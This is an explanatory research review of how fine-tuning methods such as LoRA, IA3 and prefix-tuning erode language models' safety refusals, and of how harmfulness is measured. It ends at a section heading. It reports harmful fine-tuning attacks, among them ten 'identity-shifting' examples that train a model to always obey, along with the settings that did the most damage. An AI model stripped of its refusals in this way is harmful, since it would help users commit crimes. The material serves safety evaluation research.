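# How the choice of fine-tuning method affects the harmfulness of fine-tuned language and diffusion models

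## How do the main fine-tuning methods change a model?

Fine-tuning is the further training of a neural network that has already learned general skills. During pre-training, a large language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning then uses a far smaller set of examples to adapt the model to a task, a subject or a style of answering. Developers can fine-tune a model on their own machines if its weights are public, as with Meta's Llama models. They can also use a hosted service such as OpenAI's, where they upload examples and the provider trains and runs the customised model.

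Developers fine-tune most chat models for safety before customers get them. A safety-aligned model is one that its developer trained to refuse harmful requests or, for an image generator, to avoid producing harmful content. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes two usual methods. The developer trains the model to imitate safe answers to harmful questions, or applies reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the answers that people prefer. The amount of this training varies widely. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues, 2025) notes that Meta tuned Llama 3 with data meant to maximise refusals of unsafe prompts and minimise refusals of borderline ones, while Mistral-7B-Instruct was released with no safety-specific fine-tuning. Both models follow instructions, but Mistral-7B-Instruct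 has much less safety training that later fine-tuning could undo.

Further training can undo this work, even unintentionally. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reported that fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used datasets can weaken a model's safety alignment, though to a lesser extent than harmful data. In newer tests, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) again found that purely harmless examples can compromise safety in instruction-tuned models. Its term "safety alignment drift" also covers the opposite fault, refusing too much. Providers rarely repeat the safety training after each customer's job, because it is expensive and can spoil the customisation the customer paid for.

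Fine-tuning does not always cause this loss, however. Huang and colleagues safety-trained a Llama 2 model and then fine-tuned it on SST-2, a harmless dataset for classifying the sentiment of film reviews, and the model's harmfulness barely changed. They had chosen a low learning rate partly because it had this effect. The outcome therefore depends on how the model is trained as well as on the data.

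### The three choices in a fine-tuning method

A fine-tuning method specifies which parameters to train, which objective to minimise and which optimiser settings to use. The parameters are the numbers inside the network, mostly entries of large weight matrices. The objective, or loss, is a formula that measures how badly the model does on the training examples. The optimiser repeatedly calculates how a small change in each trainable parameter would affect the loss (the gradient), then adjusts those parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

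The commonest objective is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate given answers. For a prompt x and a desired answer y made up of T tokens, the loss is

L = −(1/T) Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model assigns to the correct token, given the prompt and the part of the answer that precedes it. The loss falls as the model grows more likely to produce the answer word for word. It contains no term for refusals. If the training set has no harmful requests in it, a model can stop refusing them without any rise in the loss. Other objectives, such as DPO and ORPO, train on pairs of better and worse answers.

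The optimiser settings that matter most here are the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, the batch size, which is the number of examples used to compute each gradient, and the number of steps, which determines how long training lasts. Researchers often give the length in epochs, or full passes through the data. Taraghi and colleagues trained for one or five epochs, at learning rates of 0.00002 and 0.001, a fiftyfold difference.

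In principle, a developer can make these choices independently, combining almost any set of trainable parameters with SFT or DPO at a high or low learning rate. But published comparisons often change two of these choices at once, which makes it hard to tell which one caused a difference in safety.

### Full fine-tuning

Nearly all the models in this literature are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. Each layer has an attention block, which lets each token draw on information from other tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. The attention block has four weight matrices. One produces a "query" for each token, a second produces a "key" that is compared with queries, a third produces a "value" holding the information to pass on, and a fourth combines the results.

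Full fine-tuning updates all of these weights. If W₀ is a matrix before training, the result is W₀ + ΔW, where ΔW can be any matrix of the same shape. The popular optimiser Adam stores a running average of the gradient and another of the squared gradient for every trainable weight, and *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives this memory use as a key reason for training fewer weights. Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023) report in *QLoRA* that full fine-tuning of a model with 65 billion parameters needs more than 780 gigabytes of GPU memory, or about 12 bytes per weight. Full fine-tuning also produces a complete new copy of the model for every customised version.

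Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) is the collective name for methods that update or add only a small number of parameters and freeze the rest.

### LoRA and its variants

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, restricts the form of the update. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, started from the hypothesis that the change a model needs in order to learn a new task is much simpler than the model itself. They froze the original matrix W₀, of size d × k, and added the product of two thin matrices:

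W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

B has size d × r and A has size r × k. The rank r is small, often 4 or 8, and limits the number of independent directions in which the update can move the layer's output. Training changes only A and B. A starts with random values and B with zeros, so their product is zero and the model's behavior is unchanged at first. After training, the developer can add the product to W₀, and the resulting model runs as fast as the original. On the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut training memory from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. With a rank of 4 on the query and value matrices, the saved file shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

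Hu and colleagues found that, with Adam, changing the constant α has roughly the same effect as changing the learning rate. Two studies that both report "LoRA at rank 4" may therefore change their models by quite different amounts. They may also apply LoRA to different matrices. Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention weights, but Dettmers and colleagues had to apply LoRA to every linear layer to match full fine-tuning on large models. The rank made no difference to their results.

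QLoRA, the method of Dettmers and colleagues, reduces the memory that the frozen weights use. It stores them in 4 bits each instead of 16, converts them back to 16 bits for each calculation, and passes the gradient through them to the LoRA matrices A and B, which stay in 16 bits and are still the only weights that training changes. The 65-billion-parameter model then fits on a single 48-gigabyte card. Unlike plain LoRA, QLoRA slightly alters the model before training begins, because it rounds the frozen weights to 4 bits. The claim that performance is undiminished rests on tests of language understanding and instruction following, which do not establish that refusals are preserved equally well.

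Ordinary LoRA gives every matrix the same rank. *AdaLoRA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives a higher rank to the matrices that matter more to the task. It adds an update PΛQ to each frozen matrix, where Λ is a diagonal matrix of weights and P and Q hold the directions that those weights scale. Training updates all three factors, with a penalty that keeps the directions close to perpendicular. The algorithm scores each direction by how much the loss depends on it, and sets the least important entries of Λ to zero. The total rank budget starts a little above its target and shrinks during training. P and Q keep the values of the removed directions, so the algorithm can restore a direction that it removed by mistake.

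DoRA, short for weight-decomposed low-rank adaptation, came out of a comparison between LoRA and full fine-tuning. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DoRA*, split each column of a weight matrix into a length and a direction and tracked both during training. Under LoRA the two changed in proportion, so a large change of direction came with a large change of length. Full fine-tuning showed a weak tendency the other way, with big changes in one alongside small changes in the other. They therefore trained the two separately:

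W = m · (W₀ + BA) / ‖W₀ + BA‖

Dividing by the norm of each column scales that column to length one. Training updates A, B and the vector of lengths m, while W₀ stays frozen. The resulting pattern of changes resembled that of full fine-tuning more than LoRA's did. The analysis covered only the query and value matrices of one vision-language model, VL-BART, so it only suggests that the same is true of other models. The two thin matrices still grow with the width of the layer, so *ChainDoRA* (2026) builds them from a more compact structure while keeping the split between length and direction.

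### Scaling vectors and inserted layers

IA3, described in *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* (Liu, Tam and colleagues, 2022), gives each layer three trainable vectors instead of new matrices: one for the keys, one for the values and one for the inner activations of the feed-forward block. Each entry multiplies one activation, making it stronger or weaker. All entries start at one, which again leaves the model unchanged at first, and the original weights stay frozen. Because (l ⊙ W)x equals l ⊙ (Wx), where ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry, the developer can fold the vectors into the weight matrices after training. IA3 is much more restricted than LoRA because it can strengthen or weaken existing features but cannot mix them into new combinations within a matrix. *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023), a guide to PEFT, reports that IA3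 trains about 0.02% of the parameters in a 3-billion-parameter model, while the LoRA version in the same comparison trains 16 times as many.

Bottleneck adapters are older than either method. In *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019) inserted two small modules into every layer of a pretrained network. Each module compresses the d numbers that describe a token into a smaller set of m numbers, applies a non-linear function, expands the result back to d numbers and adds it to the original. The module's weights start near zero, so at first it passes its input through almost unchanged. Training updates the modules, the layer-normalisation parameters (which rescale activations between blocks) and the final classification layer, while the other weights stay frozen. Because of the non-linear function, an adapter cannot be merged into the existing weights,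 so it slows the model down. Hu and colleagues found that GPT-2 medium took 20% to 30% longer with adapters when it processed one short text at a time.

### Trained prompts and prefixes

The remaining methods leave the model's weights unchanged and train extra input instead. A transformer converts each input token into a vector, called an embedding, before the first layer. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) introduced prompt-tuning, which places a few extra vectors, called a soft prompt, before the text's embeddings and trains only those vectors. A soft prompt need not correspond to actual words, so training can produce inputs that no user could type.

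P-tuning works at the same point in the network. *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict* (2021), a survey of prompting methods, describes it as inserting trainable variables into the embedded input. The original weights again stay frozen.

In *Prefix-Tuning*, Li and Liang (2021) trained a sequence of "virtual tokens" that later tokens attend to as if they were real ones, and needed only about 0.1% of the model's parameters. *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Large Models* (2024) explains that prefix-tuning places trained vectors in front of the keys and values in every layer. To keep training stable, a small auxiliary network generates these vectors, and the developer discards the network afterwards.

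Despite its name, *LLaMA-Adapter* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2023) is closer to prefix-tuning than to a bottleneck adapter. It adds trainable prompts to the upper layers of a frozen LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters, along with trainable gates that control how much attention the prompts receive. The gates start at zero because the researchers reasoned that randomly initialized prompts would otherwise disturb the model early in training. Together, the prompts and gates have 1.2 million parameters.

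LoRA, IA3 and LLaMA-Adapter all start from the original model's behaviour, and bottleneck adapters start very near it, so any loss of refusals must come from training. A soft prompt with random starting values could reduce refusals before the first training step, because it changes the model's input. Freezing the model's weights does not guarantee that it will keep its refusals, since those weights now operate on different inputs.

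Prompt-tuning is also harder to train well. Lester and colleagues found that it matched full fine-tuning only in models with billions of parameters, and *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Large Models* puts the threshold at about 11 billion. When Liu, Tam and colleagues tried it on a 3-billion-parameter model, performance on held-out examples fluctuated widely during training. Taraghi and colleagues compared fine-tuning methods on models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, which is below the 11-billion threshold.

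Learning rates differ between the methods too. Zhang, Han and colleagues trained LLaMA-Adapter on the Alpaca instruction data at a rate of 0.009. That is 180 times the highest rate Dettmers and colleagues tried for full fine-tuning of the same 7-billion-parameter base model on the same data, where they searched between 0.000001 and 0.00005. Using the same learning rate for every method will probably train some of them too hard or others too little.

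Researchers classify these methods differently. Liu, Wang and colleagues put LoRA in its own class because its update merges into the weights. Taraghi and colleagues group LoRA with IA3 as adapter-based methods, which act inside the network's layers, and separate them from prompt-based methods such as prompt-tuning and P-tuning. This second grouping is more useful for safety. Prefix-tuning is usually classed as prompt-based, even though its vectors appear in every layer.

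### How many parameters each method trains

The table gives the number of parameters each method trains in a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a typical size in a model with about 7 billion parameters. For methods that do not act on a single matrix, it gives the number for a model whose embeddings have 4,096 entries.

| Method | Calculation | Trainable parameters | Applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
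| Full fine-tuning | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16,777,216 | each matrix |
| LoRA or QLoRA, rank 4 | 4 × (4,096 + 4,096) | 32,768 | each adapted matrix |
| AdaLoRA, rank 4 | as LoRA, plus 4 | 32,772 | each adapted matrix |
| DoRA, rank 4 | as LoRA, plus 4,096 | 36,864 | each adapted matrix |
| IA3 | one vector | 4,096 | each scaled activation |
| Bottleneck adapter, width 64 | 2 × 64 × 4,096 + 4,096 + 64 | 528,448 | each module, two per layer |
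| Prefix-tuning, 20 positions | 2 × 20 × 4,096 | 163,840 | each layer |
| Prompt-tuning, 20 tokens | 20 × 4,096 | 81,920 | the whole model, once |

LoRA at rank 4 trains about 0.2% as many parameters as the matrix contains, and one IA3 vector has an eighth as many as LoRA. The last column of the table changes the ranking. In a model with 32 layers, LoRA on the query and value matrices has about 2.1 million parameters and the prefix has 5.2 million, but the soft prompt stays at 81,920 regardless of the number of layers. Prompt-tuning therefore looks larger than LoRA in the table but is about 25 times smaller in the whole model. Parameter counts are useful for estimating memory and storage, but they are a poor guide to how far a method can shift behaviour, because even a small soft prompt affects the processing of every token that follows it.

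### Which methods people use

Fine-tuning is far less varied in practice than in the research literature. Taraghi and colleagues collected metadata for about 835,000 models on Hugging Face, the largest public model repository, and retrieved valid configuration files for 49,982 that used PEFT. Of these, 48,007 (96%) used LoRA, 640 used prompt-tuning, 608 used prefix-tuning, 448 used P-tuning and 100 used IA3.

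The LoRA figure probably includes many QLoRA models, since QLoRA also produces ordinary LoRA matrices. The survey counted only repositories with a PEFT configuration file, so it does not measure how common full fine-tuning is. It also leaves out private models and those inside hosted services, and it counts uploads whether or not anyone used them. Still, LoRA's lead over everything else is so large that these limitations are unlikely to change the order.

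Safety research has focused on the most widely used methods. Taraghi and colleagues observe that most earlier studies examined either full fine-tuning or a single PEFT method, typically LoRA. LoRA therefore has the most evidence, and that evidence applies to the largest number of deployed models. Most of the evidence on IA3 and the prompt-based methods comes from a handful of experiments. Prefix-tuning is nearly as common as prompt-tuning on Hugging Face, but Taraghi and colleagues left it out of their comparison because their software library did not support it for some of the models.

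## How is the harmfulness of a fine-tuned language model measured?

In most studies of fine-tuning and safety, researchers send a model a fixed set of harmful requests and collect one response to each. A judge, which may be a person, a word list or another model, rates every response, and the researchers combine the ratings into a single score. They run the test before and after fine-tuning and treat the difference as the effect of the fine-tuning. Tests of image models follow the same basic steps but need judges that can assess pictures.

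Each step involves choices, and some of them can shift the result by as much as a change of fine-tuning method.

### The requests

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* introduced the test set now called HEx-PHI. It covers 11 kinds of use that OpenAI and Meta prohibit, such as malware, fraud and violations of privacy. It leaves out tailored legal advice, medical diagnosis and high-risk government decisions, which the companies' policies also restrict, because OpenAI's models already complied with most requests of those kinds. HEx-PHI therefore tests whether a model has lost refusals it once had, and does not cover everything harmful that a model might do.

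| Request set | Harmful requests | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| HEx-PHI | 330 | 11 categories, 30 requests each |
| BeaverTails-Eval | 700 | 14 categories |
| SORRY-Bench | 440 | 44 narrow categories, 10 requests each |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 6 categories, at least 50 requests each |
| XSTest | 200 | also has 250 safe requests that resemble unsafe ones |

The sets differ in severity as well as size. SORRY-Bench includes a request for help removing a reserved-parking sign, while BeaverTails includes a request for ways to poison a teacher. A ten-point rise in compliance could therefore reflect quite different changes in harmfulness on the two sets.

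Some older sets also contain poor questions. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) found that 24 of the 520 requests in AdvBench, a popular set, ask for bomb-making instructions. Such near-copies add little information, because a model that refuses one will probably refuse the others. Their own set, StrongREJECT, includes only requests that leading models refused and that a person with internet access could answer properly within an hour. The second condition makes it possible to check whether an answer is good.

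### The responses

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a setting called temperature controls how it picks one. At temperature 0 it always picks the most probable token, so repeated tests give essentially the same response. At higher temperatures it picks less probable tokens more often, so the response varies between attempts. The HEx-PHI experiments used temperature 0, but many users will use a model at a higher temperature.

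The measured harmfulness also depends on the system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's message. In the same experiments, GPT-3.5 Turbo had a harmfulness rate of 1.8%, 4.5% or 5.5% before fine-tuning, depending on which of three system prompts it received. The researchers therefore tested each model with the same system prompt before and after fine-tuning.

### The judge

The simplest method is to search each response for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and count it as compliance if it contains none of them. A second option is a moderation classifier, but most of these are designed to detect toxic or explicit language. A third is a large language model with written scoring rules. For HEx-PHI, GPT-4 receives the company's usage policy, the request, the response and a description of each score from 1 to 5, and explains its reasoning before giving a score.

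*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* applied several judges to the same responses from GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after one epoch of training on Alpaca, a harmless instruction dataset:

| Judge | Flagged before | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 0% | 0.3% |
| Detoxify | 0% | 0.6% |
| OpenAI moderation | 0% | 1.8% |
| GPT-4 with scoring rules (score 5) | 5.5% | 31.8% |
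| Phrase list | 11.2% | 44.6% |

The first three tools are almost useless here, since instructions for fraud or malware can be polite. The phrase list detects the increase but makes errors in both directions. It classified a working answer about smuggling as a refusal because the answer contained the word "illegal". It also classified as compliance an article explaining that there is no good evidence of a link between vaccines and autism.

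GPT-4's scores agreed fairly well with human scores on 400 responses, with a rank correlation of 0.84. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.54 for the exact scores and 0.79 when the researchers divided responses into harmful and harmless at a score of 3. The published harmfulness rates count only responses that score 5, so the kappa of 0.79 does not directly validate them.

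Other judges are smaller models trained specifically to assess responses. The SORRY-Bench evaluator is a version of Mistral-7B trained on 2,640 human-labelled responses, with a reported kappa of 0.81. It classifies responses by whether they substantially fulfil the request, whereas Meta's Llama Guard 3 classifies them by whether their content is unsafe.

A judge that is equally lenient towards every model has little effect on a comparison between them. Errors that depend on the style of the response are a bigger problem, because fine-tuning changes style. If one method makes a model's responses terse and another makes them chatty, the same judge can be wrong about them at different rates.

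### Four ways to score the same responses

The refusal rate is the share of requests that the model declines. Subtracting it from 100% gives the compliance rate, which the SORRY-Bench evaluator measures. The harmfulness rate is the share of responses that the judge rates harmful, and it depends on the threshold the researchers set. Researchers who use the GPT-4 judge may also report the average score on its scale of 1 to 5.

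An average harmfulness score can hide how the individual scores are distributed. After one epoch of fine-tuning on Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's responses averaged 2.47, but 31.8% of them scored 5, meaning full compliance with the request. The others must have averaged about 1.3, close to the score for outright refusal, so the model still refused most of those requests.

The StrongREJECT score also takes into account how useful an answer would be to someone with harmful aims. The judge decides whether the model refused, then rates from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing the response was. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

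score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. An answer rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness has rescaled values of 0.75 and 0.5, and scores 0.625. A refusal scores 0, and so does a compliant answer with the lowest rating on both scales.

Suppose a model agrees to write a fraudulent email but produces only two vague sentences. The answer counts fully towards the compliance rate, but it may get less than a 5 from the GPT-4 judge, and then it doesn't count towards the harmfulness rate. If it is rated 2 for both specificity and convincingness, its StrongREJECT score is 0.25.

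Souly and colleagues compared judges' scores with the median rating of five people on 1,361 responses. On a scale from 0 to 1, harmfulness scores from a phrase list were too high by 0.48 on average, while scores from the team's own rules were off by 0.01. Most of the responses came from jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into complying, and these often produced empty or incoherent answers. The phrase list might be more accurate on a fine-tuned model that still writes fluently.

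Compliant responses can also differ in harmfulness within a single category. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) compares two fine-tuned models' responses to a request for political insults to use at a family dinner. The SORRY-Bench evaluator marked both as compliant. Perspective, a Google tool that estimates the probability that readers will find a text toxic, scored one response, a bland remark about the economy, at 0.04 and the other, a list of insults, at 0.90.

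### Why utility belongs beside harmfulness

Utility is how well a model performs ordinary tasks. A harmfulness figure is hard to interpret without a measure of utility, partly because, as Fraser and colleagues note, a model that refuses everything would get a perfect safety score and be useless.

Fine-tuning that damages a model's abilities can also make it look more dangerous than it is. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested how far fine-tuning and related techniques could raise the StrongREJECT scores of 21 open models. With no limit on lost ability, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B after full fine-tuning scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, down from 59% before fine-tuning. Such a model complies readily but may not be much help to anyone. The main results therefore include only versions that lost no more than 10% of their original MMLU-Pro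 accuracy.

A model can also score as less harmful because it is less capable. After harmful fine-tuning and similar attacks, the smallest Qwen3 base model averaged 0.76 on StrongREJECT and the 8-billion-parameter one averaged 0.84. Their refusal rates were nearly equal, at 12% and 10%, so the small model scored lower mainly because its harmful answers were of lower quality.

Fine-tuning on harmless data can substantially reduce a model's general ability. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 8.00 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and instruction-following, before fine-tuning. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* reported 7.46 after training on 100 harmful examples and 6.68 after one epoch on Alpaca, a harmless dataset. The harmfulness rate fell from 31.8% after one epoch on Alpaca to 23.0% after five. The researchers suspected that overfitting had made the model worse at answering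 harmful requests rather than more careful.

A comparison of fine-tuning methods needs to measure two kinds of utility. Tests of general ability show whether fine-tuning damaged the model's existing abilities. Accuracy on the fine-tuning task shows whether the model learned the task, which matters because a method that barely changes the model will preserve its refusals but teach it little.

### How large a difference is more than chance?

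Consider two fine-tuned versions of a model with harmfulness rates of 16.1% and 25.2% on the 330 HEx-PHI requests, figures from a published comparison of fine-tuning methods. These correspond to 53 and 83 harmful responses. If the two sets of responses are independent samples, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.161 × 0.839/330 + 0.252 × 0.748/330) ≈ 0.031

or 3.1 percentage points. The observed difference is 9.1 points, about 2.9 standard errors. Chance in the choice of requests would rarely produce a gap that large, and a 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 15 points. The data support a difference but leave its size quite uncertain.

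The two versions answered the same requests, so the samples are not independent. Some requests are easier to refuse than others, whichever version receives them. A paired analysis, which looks at the requests on which the versions behaved differently, usually gives a smaller standard error. It requires each version's result on each request, but many papers publish only the totals.

Results for a single category are much weaker evidence. With 30 requests and a rate of 20%, the 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way.

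This calculation also assumes that each method always produces the same model, but training depends on a random seed, a number that determines, for example, the order of the examples and the starting values of LoRA's matrices. Suppose each method's true rate varies across seeds with a standard deviation of 3 points. The standard error of the difference then grows from 3.1 to 5.3 points. The same 9.1-point gap is now only 1.7 standard errors, which is too small for a single run of each method to be convincing evidence of a difference.

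### Seeds, temperature and data

A standard deviation of 3 points is plausible. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B with LoRA on two harmless instruction datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, using 14,624 examples from each. They trained each model on each dataset five times with different seeds, saved the model after each of five epochs, and tested it on the 440 SORRY-Bench requests at temperatures 0 and 0.7. Fine-tuning substantially raised compliance with these requests for both models on both datasets.

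The size of the rise was less stable. After four epochs on Dolly, Llama-3.2-1B's compliance was 73% with one seed and 82% with another, though the method, data and settings were identical. A nine-point difference between two single runs, as large as the one in the worked example, can therefore arise without any difference in method. This was the widest gap that Fraser and colleagues found, and the model is very small, so it should not serve as a typical error bar.

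Results also varied when the same model was tested repeatedly at temperature 0.7, and they varied more after fine-tuning than before. One fine-tuned Llama model scolded the user for a racist request on one attempt and fulfilled it on another. For the Llama models, average compliance was always higher at temperature 0.7 than at 0, but the ranges across seeds overlapped so much that a researcher with one run could have concluded the opposite. Temperature had no clear effect on the Mistral models. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) found that none of 50 harmful requests drew an unsafe answer from Llama 2 on a single attempt, but half drew at least one when they asked each 100 times.

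Fraser and colleagues kept the Dolly and Alpaca questions but replaced the answers with ones written by Llama-3.2-1B, the model being trained. Training on these answers raised compliance far less than training on the originals, and one epoch on the self-written Dolly answers even lowered it. They concluded that new content does more damage than the mechanics of LoRA or 4-bit storage. The result could also arise because a model already assigns high probability to its own answers, so training on them changes the weights less. Either way, a comparison of fine-tuning methods would be hard to interpret if each method used a different dataset.

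Datasets with the same number of examples can still differ in length. Dolly has more tokens than Alpaca, and fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on it cost $37.95, against $17.42 for Alpaca. GPT-4o-mini also became less compliant after fine-tuning, unlike the open models. OpenAI's logs recorded a safety evaluation before the model was released to the customer, and Fraser and colleagues suspected that further safeguards were at work. Experiments on a hosted service therefore measure the combined effect of the fine-tuning method and the provider's safeguards.

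### When a single letter counts as harmful

All of these problems concern models that still answer in sentences. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) showed what can happen when a model does not. They fine-tuned two Llama and two Qwen models with LoRA on five harmless datasets: Alpaca, school mathematics problems (GSM8K), science questions with reasoning (Science10k), multiple-choice science questions (ARC) and true-or-false questions about a passage (BoolQ). They then tested the models on 1,840 harmful requests (1,200 from BeaverTails, 440 from SORRY-Bench and 200 from XSTest). Llama Guard 3 and the SORRY-Bench evaluator judged the responses.

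The correct response to an ARC question is one letter. After training on ARC, some models also responded to harmful requests with single letters, and Llama Guard labelled many of these responses unsafe. For the version of Qwen-8B with the best ARC accuracy, the harmfulness rate rose from 6.8% to 35.8%. This rise overstates the loss of safety, because a letter such as "C" cannot help anyone commit a crime. Llama Guard also labelled a response unsafe when Llama-8B, trained on BoolQ, answered "FALSE" to a request for help destroying evidence of a murder.

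The error affected the models differently. On ARC, the rate for Llama-8B rose only from 5.1% to 6.5%. On BoolQ, the rate for Qwen-4B fell from 27.0% to 5.2%. A study of only one of these models could have reported serious damage, no damage, or an improvement.

A different scoring rule would remove these false alarms but could create the opposite problem. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025), a comparison of judges, includes a template that counts a response as a refusal if it contains nothing relevant to the request. Under that rule, a single-letter response counts as safe, and a model that has lost the ability to hold a conversation scores as very safe.

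Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting perplexity alongside safety. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, calculated here from the probabilities that a separate model, GPT-2, assigns to the response. High values suggest text that is not ordinary English. In their Qwen-4B results, average harmfulness rose with perplexity. However, perplexity can be low for endlessly repeated text, which is easy to predict, so reading a sample of the responses is also worthwhile.

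The measures still gave different results when the models wrote normally. After training on Alpaca, compliance rates were generally higher than harmfulness rates, because some answers engaged with a request without saying anything unsafe. Between the first and fifth epochs, Llama-1B's harmfulness rate fell and its compliance rate rose overall, so whether longer training made the model safer depends on the measure used.

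The choice of requests also affected measured harmfulness. With Llama Guard as the judge in both cases, Llama-8B trained on GSM8K had a harmfulness rate well below the original model's on SORRY-Bench, but above it on a set of 500 clearly malicious BeaverTails requests. Hossain and colleagues also found only partial agreement between measures across 48 combinations of model and attack. Changes in the StrongREJECT score had a rank correlation of 0.71 with changes on another safety benchmark, JailbreakBench, and 0.54 with changes under the scoring rules used for HEx-PHI. Benchmarks that correlate at this level will usually both show a large loss of safety, but they can easily rank two similar methods differently.

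### What a comparison of methods has to hold fixed and report

To isolate the effect of the fine-tuning method, researchers need to start from the same safety-aligned model and train it on the same examples in the same chat format. They also need to test every version, including the original, with the same requests, system prompt, temperature and judge. Fraser and colleagues advise changing one variable at a time and point out that it is easy to change two by accident. For example, if the batch size and number of epochs are fixed, a larger dataset also means more training steps.

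The learning rate is an exception, since different methods need different rates. Vishnubhotla and colleagues suggest choosing settings by accuracy on the fine-tuning task, as a developer would, and then measuring safety. This compares methods at a similar level of task success, provided the search for good settings was equally thorough for each.

Hossain and colleagues instead tried 40 settings for most combinations of model and attack and kept the most harmful result that stayed within their utility limit. This estimates what a determined attacker could achieve, while choosing settings by task accuracy estimates what an ordinary developer is likely to get. A method could look safe by one standard and unsafe by the other. The highest of 40 noisy scores is probably partly due to luck, so researchers should test the winning setting again with new seeds.

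A comparison of fine-tuning methods should report the harmfulness rate before and after fine-tuning, the number of training runs and how much the results varied between runs. It should also report task accuracy, general ability and a check that the responses are coherent. A second judge and a second set of requests help show whether the ranking of methods depends on the test. Results on safe requests that resemble harmful ones, such as those in XSTest, would show whether a method that appears to preserve safety has only made the model refuse more requests of all kinds.

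## Does it matter which parameters are trained?

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) was the first paper to directly compare how fine-tuning methods affect safety. Its main experiments used full fine-tuning on Llama-2-7b-Chat, and an appendix compared this with LoRA, LLaMA-Adapter and prefix-tuning on the same model.

They used three datasets. The first contained 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. The second contained ten "identity-shifting" examples, which include nothing explicitly harmful but train the model to present itself as an assistant that always obeys. The third was Alpaca, a harmless instruction dataset, from which they removed 1,902 safety-related examples. The table shows harmfulness rates on HEx-PHI, as judged by GPT-4.

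| Training data | Before | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | LLaMA-Adapter | Prefix-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 0.3% | 80.0% | 80.6% | 67.6% | 42.4% |
| 10 identity-shifting examples | 0% | 72.1% | 67.3% | 13.9% | 0% |
| Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% | 25.2% | 26.4% | 24.8% |

On the 100 harmful examples, full fine-tuning and LoRA differed by two responses, and prefix-tuning did about half as much damage. The methods differed more on the identity-shifting examples, where full fine-tuning and LoRA still removed most refusals but the prefix-tuned model gave no response that scored 5. On Alpaca, by contrast, full fine-tuning did the least damage, and the three PEFT methods did almost equal damage.

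The researchers chose the settings differently for different rows. For the two small datasets, they acted as an attacker and searched for the most damaging settings for each PEFT method, which led them to train for 10 to 30 epochs, compared with 5 for full fine-tuning. For Alpaca, they acted as an ordinary developer, using the officially recommended settings for each method and training for one epoch.

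The attack rows probably reflect how well each method learns a new behaviour from very few examples. Training on harmful answers directly teaches the model to comply, so a method that fits the examples more closely produces a more harmful model. Prefix-tuning may have scored well only because it learned less. A prefix that had learned nothing from the ten identity-shifting examples would also have scored 0%. On Alpaca, by contrast, the model loses refusals as a side effect of learning something else, so there is no reason to expect the method that learns best to cause the largest loss.

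Most of the reversal, however, has a simpler cause, which is batch size. The Alpaca runs used a batch size of 128 for full fine-tuning and 16 for the PEFT methods. With about 50,000 examples, full fine-tuning therefore took roughly 390 training steps and the PEFT methods took 3,100. When the same paper tested full fine-tuning on Alpaca at a batch size of 16, with the learning rate unchanged, the harmfulness rate was 23.6%. Batch size therefore accounts for 7.5 of the 9.1 points between full fine-tuning and LoRA. Full fine-tuning was still 1.2 to 2.8 points below the PEFT methods, but the standard error of such a difference is more than 3 points.

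On harmless data, raising the learning rate for full fine-tuning from 0.00002 to 0.00005, with the batch size still at 16, gave a rate of 46.4%, far above that of any PEFT method. Changing the learning rate therefore had a larger effect than switching methods.

This was a small experiment on one model. The table gives a single figure for each combination, with no measure of variation between seeds, and the paper measures general ability only for versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The experiment does show that freezing the original weights offers no protection by itself. LLaMA-Adapter and prefix-tuning leave all of those weights unchanged, yet the model lost about a quarter of its refusals when fine-tuned on harmless data with either method.

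### Four PEFT methods on four models

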